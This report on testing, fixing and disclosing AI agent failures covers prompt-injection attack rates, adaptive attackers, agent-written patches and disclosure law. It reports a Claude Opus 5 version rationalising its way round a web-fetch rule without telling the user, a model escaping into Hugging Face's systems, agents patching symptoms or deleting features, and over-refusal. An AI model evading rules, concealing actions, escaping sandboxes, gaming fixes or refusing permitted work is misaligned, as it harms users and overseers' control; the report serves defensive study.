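With Opus 4.5, the preview's safeguards stopped only about one in 20 of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while the new ones stopped more than four in five. The new safeguards included better filters on the material Claude reads and a better way of guiding the model once a filter flags something. Anthropic had also trained its models to resist injection, but the filters mattered more in this test. Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 with the preview's safeguards would have cut the rate of successful attacks from 10.8% to 7.6%, while keeping Sonnet 4.5 and adopting the new safeguards would have cut it to 1.9%.

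These figures are weaker evidence about a whole class of attacks, because the attacker used techniques that Anthropic already knew about.

The results also depend on what the agent is doing. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

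Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) compares four models on three kinds of work. Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, first without safeguards and then with them. All four models used extended thinking, which means they wrote out their reasoning before acting.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, then 2.09% | 7.14%, then 5.11% | 31.5%, then 0.08% |
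| Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, then 0.09% | 2.25%, then 1.46% | 0.93%, then 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45%, then 0.41% | 0.82%, then 0.46% | 29.7%, then 0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56%, then 0.18% | 0.54%, then 0.25% | 3.70%, then 0% |

Opus 5 was much harder to attack than Opus 4.8, but the coding result probably overstates the improvement. The attacker in that test had practised on earlier models, and Opus 5 might have done worse against one that had practised on Opus 5. The browsing result is better evidence of a general improvement, because Anthropic never used those 129 environments in training.

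Resistance to prompt injection in one setting can carry over poorly to another, as Mythos 5 shows. In June, Anthropic reported that the model had the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection by Gray Swan, a security company. A month later, nearly 30% of the browsing attacks tried on it worked when its safeguards were off.

The zeros in the last column come from "auto mode", which combines a filter on what the model reads with a second check on what it is about to do, so an attack has to get past both. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 1,290 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.23%, by the arithmetic in the section on statistical models. But the total comes from ten attempts in each of 129 environments, and attempts in the same environment have a lot in common. Counting only environments, up to 2.3% of similar ones could still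 be vulnerable. The zeros also don't apply to customers who have the incoming filter but not auto mode, because Anthropic left out that setup.

These tests changed too much between 2025 and 2026 to form a trend. Opus 5's 3.70% doesn't establish a decline from Opus 4.5's 1.4%, because only one of the figures includes safeguards. A good result can also go out of date. Opus 4.6 withstood every coding attack in February, but 7% of coding attacks worked on the newer Opus 4.8 in July. The attacker may have improved, the scenarios may have become harder, or the newer model may have been worse. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card, which covers prompt injection again.

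### What a 1% rate means

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". This rate is the chance that an attack works once the agent encounters it, so a customer's risk also depends on how many attacks the agent encounters.

Suppose an agent reads about 100,000 pages a year, or 2,000 a week, and one page in 10,000 contains an attack. It will encounter about ten attacks a year. At the 1.4% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 with the new safeguards, the chance that at least one succeeds is 13%. At the 10.7% rate for Sonnet 4 with the preview's safeguards, it is 68%. The fix helped a great deal, but if a million people used the better version, about 130,000 would still suffer a successful attack each year.

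If one page in 1,000 contained an attack, the chance for each customer would be 76%, even with the better version. No company appears to publish the true share of pages that contain attacks. That share could rise as agents become more common, because a single attack on a public page can work on every agent that reads it.

This calculation assumes that every attack has the same, independent chance of success, which isn't true of real attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from a Gray Swan test that used stronger attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that attacks work easily in some situations and almost never in others.

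The July test of Opus 5 is a clearer case. In computer use, the attacker succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in one of the 14 scenarios, so the success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%. An engineer would learn more from examining that scenario than from the average, and an attacker who found it would have no reason to try the others.

### Attackers who adapt

Companies also use outside attackers to test fixes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Only about one in 30 attempts succeeded (more than 60,000 in total), but most of the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Zou and colleagues turned the strongest attacks into a benchmark called ART.

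By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting ART scores because its models had been scoring at or near the maximum for several releases. The models may have learned to resist injection in general, or only attacks like those in ART. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that published defences did far worse against attackers who adapted to them than in their original tests.

Anthropic now reports results on a newer benchmark that it built with Gray Swan, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, and other developers. The benchmark follows a second public competition and contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. The attacks were chosen because they worked on several models. This table shows how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded.

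| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic published this comparison and helped build the test, so it is not a neutral judge. But it ran its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models as the public gets them, which may include safeguards and would then favour the rivals. The two OpenAI results are almost the same, so OpenAI's new generation was not much harder to attack in this way. Because the list of attacks is fixed, this benchmark could become too easy, as ART did.

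OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that keeps learning. OpenAI trained a language model with rewards for finding successful attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker can try an idea on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's full reasoning, and improve the attack before committing to it. Some of its attacks made the agent carry out harmful tasks over tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and it sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

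OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that still work and repeats the process. It also uses these attacks to improve filters, instructions and monitoring. By December 2025, every Atlas user had a model retrained this way.

In this version of the launch-and-patch cycle, OpenAI looks for failures itself instead of relying on customers to find them. This has an advantage over waiting for reports, because OpenAI can see the agent's reasoning and outsiders can't. OpenAI reported that its automated attacker found strategies that neither its human testers nor outside researchers had found. In Anthropic's experience, human experts consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. Both could be right, since a machine can search more widely than a person, while a person can think of an attack unlike anything in the machine's training.

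However, OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before or after the retraining. A better experiment than repeating the attacks used in training, which the new model should easily resist, would be to train a new attacker against it and measure how much longer that attacker takes to succeed. If it succeeds just as quickly by other means, the retraining protected the model only against the specific attacks it was trained on.

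After Comet's first fix proved incomplete, Brave warned that all AI browsers are open to attacks of this kind, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI recommends that users keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need. This doesn't make attacks less likely to succeed, but it limits what a successful attacker can reach, which is probably the safer protection to rely on.

### Training on examples and training on reasons

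Retraining has the best chance of removing the cause of a failure because it changes the model's own tendencies, but whether it succeeds depends on the training examples. If engineers retrain the email agent on a thousand invoices it should have kept, it may learn to keep invoices and still delete four years of similar photographs.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. One test put a model into fictional dilemmas in which it could misbehave. Training a model directly on similar cases improved its score on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. An engineer who looked only at the first score would have concluded that the fix worked.

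Training the model to advise other people on ethical dilemmas was more effective. It reduced the model's own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is a very different task from acting. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. A plausible explanation is that a model can apply reasons to new situations more easily than it can apply examples of what to do in particular ones.

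This is encouraging, but it may not be typical. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update dates from December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so knowing that teaching reasons can work better had not solved the problem.

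OpenAI's long-running model falls somewhere in between. It scored better on tests built from its own failures, and the improvement carried over to real use. Its monitor was also new, so the retraining may account for only part of the improvement in real use.

The audits are the most useful part of Kutasov and colleagues' design for anyone checking a fix. A company could withhold some known failures from the engineers who write the fix and use them only for the final check. This takes little extra work, but it works only if the company has enough known failures to split into two groups.

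### Repairs to code

Many fixes to an agent change the harness rather than the model. The harness is ordinary software, and companies such as Anthropic now have AI write most of their software, so another agent may well write the fix for a flaw in an agent's permissions.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how good such repairs are by giving 11 AI agents 213 security flaws to fix in 32 open-source projects written in C or C++. For each flaw, an agent received the project's code, a crash report, and an input that triggered the crash. It could edit and run the program as often as its $5 budget allowed.

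Earlier benchmarks mostly checked whether the program still crashed on the original input. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks in one of them. Shen and colleagues found two problems with that result. About a quarter of the patches by three leading agents closely resembled the ones human developers had written, so the agents may have remembered the answers. The agents also tended to change the code where the program crashed, even when the mistake was elsewhere.

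The researchers therefore moved old flaws into newer versions of the projects and rewrote the surrounding code so that a remembered patch would no longer fit. They chose flaws whose cause was outside the chain of functions running when the program crashed. They tested each patch on many variations of the crashing input, and on harmless inputs to see whether the program still worked correctly.

The same Codex agent stopped the reported crash in 97.2% of the new tasks. Its patches also stopped the related crashes in 81.7%, and in 59.2% they did so without damaging the program's normal behaviour, the best result of the 11 agents. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved. Raising the budget to $25 increased Codex's 59.2% to only 61.5%, so the budget was not the only reason it failed.

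The three figures correspond closely to an example, a class and a cause. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the reported crash but failed a later check, 41 addressed only the symptom. In these, the agent had added a small condition at the point of the crash, but the same bad data could still cause problems by another path.

In one case from the older benchmark, for example, the first stage of a program sometimes packaged its data wrongly, which made the second stage crash. The human developer corrected the packaging, while the agent added a check to the second stage that refused data of the wrong type. This stopped the reported crash, but other parts of the second stage had no such check. In some cases the program would now also accept badly packaged data and silently produce a wrong answer, which is arguably worse than a crash because a crash gets noticed.

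Some agents removed the feature instead. One avoided a crash by deleting the block of code that read certain details from encrypted connections. The email company also removed a feature, the delete function, but its engineers knew what they had removed and planned to put it back.

Even 59.2% is slightly too high. Shen and colleagues read the Codex patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1% left the cause partly unrepaired, which lowers the true figure to about 55%. But they had chosen flaws that were hard to trace, so agents should do better on an ordinary mix. OpenAI has also since released stronger models than GPT-5.6 Sol.

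The result doesn't transfer directly to harnesses, whose faults often involve permissions rather than memory errors in C. The problem may be worse in harnesses. A memory error usually crashes the program and leaves a report, but an agent with too much authority causes no crash, so a bad repair is harder to notice. Reviewers also don't have a correct version to compare the repair with, as the researchers did. OpenAI made the same mistake of guarding a symptom in its failed containment of July 2026, when it closed only the routes it knew about.

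A team can partly protect itself by asking for more than proof that the reported failure has stopped. When Shen and colleagues dropped the check that compared the program's output with the correct version's, the agents' average score rose by 8.1 percentage points. They read all 18 Codex patches that only this check had caught, and none had fixed the flaw.

### Side effects

A fix that holds can still cause a new problem, usually that the agent refuses legitimate work. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests it should have accepted.

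The July card allows a comparison of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 on 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones, each run ten times. Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests and completed 91.6% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 refused 89.0% and completed 99.8%. If a company received 100 malicious requests and 10,000 permitted ones, Sonnet 5 would refuse about three more of the malicious requests than Opus 5 and fail to complete about 820 more of the permitted ones. These are different models, so one fix doesn't account for the whole gap, but a company needs both rates to judge whether a stricter model is an improvement.

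Companies can later adjust a fix so that it blocks fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, says Fable 5.1's filters stop fewer harmless requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch, but still more than Opus 5's do. Anthropic accepted this because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, and it wanted a wider safety margin while it improved the filters. Customers who gave up on Fable 5 in its first weeks because it refused their work would have seen only the first version of the fix.

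A safeguard can also make a system behave worse. When certain filters stop Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 takes over the conversation. Anthropic found that this made the combined system behave slightly worse on some measures, because Opus 4.8 is less well-behaved. Anthropic still thinks the combination is safer, since the older model is less capable of doing harm. That is a reasonable judgement, though customers might be surprised that a safety filter can bring back an older model's faults.

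Some changes make an agent harder to attack in one setting but easier to attack in another. With extended thinking on, the share of attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.8 fell from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. A company that tested extended thinking only on coding could turn it on everywhere and make its browser agent easier to attack.

How much a filter helps also depends on the model it protects. In the coding test, filters reduced successful attacks on Opus 5 from about 45 in 8,000 to 14. Successful attacks on Mythos 5 fell only from about 36 to 33, perhaps because the model already resisted the attacks that the filter could recognise. Filters therefore need to be retested on each new model.

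Changes that look good separately can also do harm together, as the GPT-4o update suggested. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten changes can be switched on or off in 1,024 ways. A company that ships a new model every few weeks will test only a few of them.

### What laboratory tests leave out

The users in these experiments are mostly scripts that give the agent a clear task and leave its safeguards alone. Real users may switch off a safeguard that interrupts them, approve an action without reading it, or give an instruction such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which OpenAI advises against. A vague instruction makes it easier for hidden text to misdirect the agent, so attacks could succeed more often in ordinary use than in tests with clear instructions.

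Real attackers have both disadvantages and advantages compared with simulated ones. Anthropic points out that its test attackers get many attempts and can practise on the exact scenarios, while real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent and risk detection each time they try. This makes the published rates pessimistic, but real attackers can also start from the finished product and keep going for as long as it is on sale, whereas test attackers stop when the test ends. Anthropic had previously paid outsiders to attack its latest model directly, which comes closer to these conditions, but that programme was not yet ready for Opus 5 when the model was released.

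A model may notice that it is being tested. Opus 5 mentioned this suspicion less often than other recent Claude models, but Anthropic examined its internal activity and found cases where it took a possible grader into account without writing so. A fix that works partly because the model expects to be graded may work less well when nobody is grading it.

The next model may also have abilities that the fix wasn't designed to handle. During internal use, a nearly finished version of Opus 5 had clear instructions not to fetch web pages by a particular method. It reasoned that, on one interpretation, the rule didn't apply, then fetched a page that way and didn't tell the user. A less capable model might not have thought of that argument, so the instruction would have passed a test on that model. Anthropic saw attempts to get around filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions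 it monitored.

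## How failures and fixes are disclosed

Anthropic chose to publish its attack success rates and its account of Opus 5 fetching web pages by a forbidden method. No customer could have discovered either from the outside. Makers of ordinary software have had decades to work out how people who find flaws should report them to those who can fix them, and when both should tell the public. AI companies have borrowed much of this process, but several parts of it suit agents poorly.

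### The routine for ordinary software

OCaml, an open-source programming language, has a fairly typical process. Someone who finds a serious flaw reports it privately. The security team acknowledges the report within three working days. One member takes charge of it, contacts the maintainers of the affected code, applies for a CVE number and works out which versions have the flaw. Everyone involved then agrees on an embargo, usually 90 days, during which nobody publishes the details. When the fix is ready, the project releases it with an advisory, a public notice describing the flaw and what users should do.

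The process can be much quicker than 90 days. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into many other programs, received a report of a flaw on 14 April 2026. They warned a private list of software distributors on 23 April and released the fix and the advisory together on 29 April (curl, 2026).

An embargo matters most when several companies have the same flaw. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) explains that if one company releases its fix early, outsiders can study the fix and work out how to attack the others. The CVE number matters most after the embargo ends. Many companies run scanners that compare their installed software with the public catalogue, so a customer can learn about the flaw even if they have never heard of the researcher and don't read the maker's website.

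### Where agents fit badly

This routine was designed for customers who have their own copy of a program and need to update it. A company that hosts its agent can change the model or the harness without customers noticing, and it may decide not to tell them because they have nothing to install. But customers still need to know whether the flaw affected them before the fix. A release note about "improved handling of similar messages" would not have prompted the email agent's thirty other victims to ask their suppliers for copies of the missing invoices while the suppliers still had them.

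Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw can often supply an input that triggers it every time, but an attack on an agent might work in only 5% of attempts. An engineer who tries that attack ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it work, and could close the report in good faith. The engineer would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A useful report therefore has to include the success rate, the number of attempts and the model version, and the company may have replaced that version before anyone reads the report.

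A CVE entry normally identifies a safe version of the product. For prompt injection there may be no such version, as Perplexity and OpenAI discovered when researchers got past their first fixes. A company can still publish an entry for one attack route into one product and say it has closed that route, which gives customers a limited claim they can check.

The hardest disagreements are about whether a flaw exists. When Muse read Signal messages using a broad permission granted during setup, it was arguably working as designed. Companies reasonably say they can't treat every harmful use of a feature as a defect, because an agent that can send email can always send the wrong email. But once a company classes a problem as expected behaviour, it has no fix to announce, and the warning ends up in documentation that few existing customers will reread.

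### Bounties without advisories

Many companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who privately report flaws. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, collected three bounties for using prompt injection to take over AI agents and obtain secret credentials. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, which all help programmers manage projects on GitHub.

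According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025. In November it raised its severity rating for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100. It also updated the security section of the tool's documentation. GitHub first called its flaw a "known issue" that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid $1,337, according to ThreatCluster. None of the three companies published an advisory or a CVE entry.

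Programmers often keep a tool at one version until they have a reason to change it, and a scanner can't flag a vulnerable version if the catalogue has no entry for the flaw. Guan had also found the same weakness in three companies' products, which is the kind of case embargoes are meant for. A public notice at the end of an embargo could have warned a fourth company to check its own agent.

The Next Web attributes the silence partly to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in agents. That may explain some hesitation, but it is a weak excuse here. These tools had version numbers and ran in customers' own projects, and an attacker could have used the stolen credentials like any other stolen credentials. The companies could have published ordinary advisories that admitted the fix was partial.

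Anthropic did use the ordinary route for a later flaw. In August 2026, researchers presented critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at Black Hat, a security conference. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that all three companies released mitigations, and that Anthropic issued several patches for Claude Code and gave the flaw a CVE number. Anthropic may have changed its policy, or it may find it easier to write an advisory when it has a patch to offer. It may also have seen no point in staying silent about a flaw that had been presented publicly.

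A bounty programme's scope affects which failures a company hears about. Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets a model past its safeguards. Google paid for prompt attacks and for extracting training data, but excluded jailbreaks. Meta restricted its programmes to privacy and security problems, and DeepSeek had no bounty of this kind. None of these categories would clearly have covered the accountant's invoices, which involved no attack, so she would have had to write to customer support.

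Bounty programmes now also receive many reports of flaws found with AI. Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from about $17 million to 344 a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*. The average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. In the same week, Apple limited how many bugs one researcher could submit and Google changed its bounty amounts. A limit reduces the workload of the staff who read the reports, but a researcher who has reached it and finds another serious flaw may have to choose between waiting to report the flaw and publishing it.

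Companies have been more open in some of their postmortems. OpenAI admitted mistakes by its staff in its long accounts of the GPT-4o update and the break-in at Hugging Face, but both failures were already public. Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure is better evidence of openness because two of the victims had not noticed anything.

### What two indexes found

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked up what companies had published about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. They looked for 45 facts about each agent, eight of which concerned safety. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries and left them blank. Blanks were most common for business agents, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety entries, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information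 in only one.

The index suggests that companies are more willing to accept reports of problems than to publish their own safety findings. Eighteen of the 30 agents had a bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities, but for 25 of the 30 the company had published no results from its own safety tests. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than on the model inside it. Leon Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the model. An agent's tools, memory and permissions can all cause failures that a report on the model would miss.

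A company with a blank entry may still have tested its agent, because Staufer and colleagues used only public sources. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. A published incident also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is bad. Eight of the 30 agents had known incidents or security concerns, including Claude Code, which had the fullest safety record, and Manus, which had one of the emptiest.

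For 21 of the agents, the researchers found no sign that the agent tells people by default that it is an AI. Someone who receives a strange email from such an agent may blame a careless person and not think to report it to the agent's maker.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Much of that fall may come from a harder test, because 55 of the questions were new and only nine were unchanged. The set of companies also changed, and only seven submitted their own reports, down from 14. Individual companies' scores fell by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral), so the lower average does not show that the whole industry became a third more secretive.

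The scores for monitoring after release are more relevant to how agents are launched and patched. They cover seven items, including bug bounties, a process for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers, and disclosure of security and misuse incidents. The average was 43%. IBM scored 100%, OpenAI 71%, Anthropic 57%, Google 43% and Meta 29%, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored 0%.

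All 13 companies published change logs for their models, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not explain how they number and retire versions. Customers of those six may be unable to tell whether they are still using the version that failed. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their mitigations worked, so customers of the other ten had no published test results showing whether a change had helped.

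Both indexes predate Muse, dots and the July 2026 disclosures. They also measure whether a company has published something, which is easier to judge than whether it published everything important. A company could earn the point for publishing a change log even if the log omitted a fix.

### A common way to report AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes adapting the software routine to AI. Researchers would use a standard form that gives a company enough detail to reproduce a flaw and judge its importance. Companies would accept reports about much more than security, and would promise not to sue researchers acting in good faith or close their accounts. A shared system would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect, since many AI products use the same few models and a trick that works on one model often works on others.

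In Guan's case, the proposed standard form, which states an attack's success rate, might have prevented GitHub's reply that it could not reproduce the problem. The proposed shared system would have sent his first report to all three companies at once, but he would have had to trust it with details that an attacker would pay for.

Accepting more kinds of report is harder. It would give the accountant somewhere to send her complaint, but also attract complaints from people who just dislike an answer, and from AI agents that produce thousands of plausible reports. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, wrote that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and then more than 40 in one month. That is about 240 times the earlier rate. Around three quarters contained something worth looking at, so he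 could not safely ignore them.

### Ten minutes

On 11 August 2026, OCaml's security team received a report that cohttp, a library for building web servers, had a flaw that could expose files outsiders were not supposed to see. OCaml's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026) records that the proposed fix became public on 14 August and the release containing it followed on 20 August.

In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the library, describes posting the fix publicly so that more people could check it. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests that tested for the same kind of flaw. Other users of the library had to wait another six days for the release.

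Bots try this sort of request on web servers all the time, so the timing could be partly a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's test with an AI agent is stronger evidence. Before studying the fix, he pointed the agent at the affected code and told it roughly what kind of problem to look for. It found several related flaws and wrote a working attack on his test server in under a minute. He concluded that attackers now need only a rumour of a flaw to exploit it, and that keeping the details secret no longer delays them much.

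He also cites an experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 could exploit 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities (87%) when it had their CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. GPT-4 is now very old, and newer models need less help. A published description is therefore less useful to attackers, but secrecy also protects defenders less, since someone else's agent may find the flaw without a hint.

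He also uses the average time between a patch and the first attack on the flaw it repairs. It was about 63 days in 2018–19 and is now minus seven, meaning that attacks begin, on average, a week before the patch. The average can be negative even when most first attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the average would be minus seven, but users who updated promptly would have been safe in nine of the ten cases. The figure also leaves out flaws that nobody ever exploited.

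**The case for delay** is that developers need time to write a fix and users need time to install it. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz used AI models to find flaws in PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites. They confirmed that an attacker could use one of them to take over sites built with WordPress and Drupal. According to a timeline quoted by Willison (2026), Wiz reported the flaws on 24 August, PHP's security team acknowledged the report on 21 September, and patched versions came out on 21 October. If Wiz had published on the day it reported the flaws, those sites would have been exposed to a known attack for 58 days with no patch.

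AI has made that problem bigger. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and researchers access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reported that people had confirmed more than 1,500 of its critical findings, but maintainers had patched only about 100. Publishing the confirmed findings immediately would have revealed about 1,400 serious, unpatched flaws to attackers.

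**The case for speed** is that somebody else may already know about the flaw. Some open-source maintainers now assume that if one person used a language model to find a flaw, others can too, so they no longer use embargoes. Secrecy also slows the repair, because fewer people can help write and check it. Stanley (2026), writing on a mailing list for open-source security, objects that public AI services are slow and expensive, so it is misleading to call finding the same flaw again trivial. He argues that someone with enough time and money could find any vulnerability. He still advises avoiding embargoes unless they are necessary.

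How long a flaw is worth keeping secret depends on how quickly others are likely to find it. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each day of discovering it independently. The chance of discovery is then 14% over a 15-day embargo like curl's and 60% over the customary 90 days. If AI raises the daily chance to 5%, those figures rise to 54% and 99%. The daily chances are invented, but the example suggests that long embargoes could become nearly useless while short ones still protect a fair number of people.

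The cohttp case is also weaker evidence against embargoes than it appears, because Madhavapeddy ended the secrecy himself when he posted the fix. The danger came from the six days between the public fix and a release that people could install. The curl project avoided this gap by publishing both together. That requires enough trusted people to check the fix in private. A company can pay for those people, but a small volunteer project may not have them.

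A company that hosts its own agent can disclose a flaw as soon as it has confirmed that the fix works, because customers don't have to install an update. The main reason to wait longer is that another company may have the same flaw. Disclosing a flaw right after fixing it is riskier for makers of agents that people install themselves, such as OpenClaw, because many users will not have updated yet.

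The public catalogue is also falling behind. GitHub, which issues CVE numbers for many open-source projects, used to issue one in two or three days, but Craig-Wood said it now takes three to four weeks. He releases fixes with "CVE-PENDING" in place of the number. Attackers can read the fix immediately, but a company that relies on a scanner may not hear about it for a month.

### What the law requires

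Four laws in California, New York and the EU require some companies to report some failures. Three of these duties were in force in December 2026.

| Law | In force? | Who reports | What | To whom, and how soon | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a public safety authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only through an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
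| New York's RAISE Act | No; starts on 1 January 2027 | Large developers of similar models | Much the same kinds of incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Through the office's yearly report |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duty since August 2025, penalties since August 2026 | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage and violations of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | No general duty to publish |
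| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from December 2027 | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and severe security incidents | National cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours, with more detail within 72 | The maker must tell affected users |

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the EU's code or in some other way. When Wan and colleagues checked in 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed all of it, and xAI had signed part. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed. Wan and colleagues also note that the Act requires little public disclosure from model developers, so customers could still know nothing even with a good reporting system.

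The two American laws have high thresholds because legislators wrote them for catastrophes. The AI Incident Database lists a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly deleted most of the files in a start-up founder's home directory. Nobody was hurt, so neither state law would apply. The Cyber Resilience Act might apply if regulators decided that an agent's own mistake could count as a security incident.

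The US has no federal reporting law of this kind, but its consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can demand documents. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC can use such demands to obtain internal documents that no reporting law covers, but only if it already suspects a problem. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator for advanced AI. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

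### Three failures under these laws

Suppose a fault in a personal agent sends some users' conversations to strangers. California's law would not require a report unless the leak led to something far worse, and New York's probably would not either once it takes effect. In Europe, the AI Act could apply if the fault was in one of the most capable models, because leaking private messages may violate a fundamental right. The EU's code of practice would then give the model's maker up to 15 days to report the leak. If the fault was in another company's harness, the model's maker might have nothing to report.

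The Cyber Resilience Act fits better if people install the agent as an app. Under the act, a leak of confidential data could count as a severe security incident, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The clearest duty comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which is not about AI. A company must report a breach of personal data to the authorities within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

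An unreleased model from another company entered Hugging Face's systems. This seems like the sort of event an AI safety law should cover, but California's law might not require the developer to report it. Under that law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer would also have to report if the model had deceived it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke that, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that openly looked for another route out of its sandbox might not meet that description.

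The EU's code comes closer, because it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. It is less clear how far the AI Act applies to a research model that the company never offered in Europe. The Cyber Resilience Act would not apply to the model, because nobody had put it on the market. It might apply to the maker of the software that the model broke through, if regulators accept an AI agent as the "malicious actor" in the law's definition of an exploited vulnerability. The company that suffered the break-in might have to report stolen personal data, perhaps before it knew whose model had taken it.

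If a company fixes a prompt injection flaw before anyone exploits it, none of the four laws requires a report in December 2026. There has been no incident, and the Cyber Resilience Act's current duty begins only when someone exploits the flaw. The company could therefore pay the researcher, repair the agent and tell nobody, as long as it was right that no attacker had already exploited the flaw.

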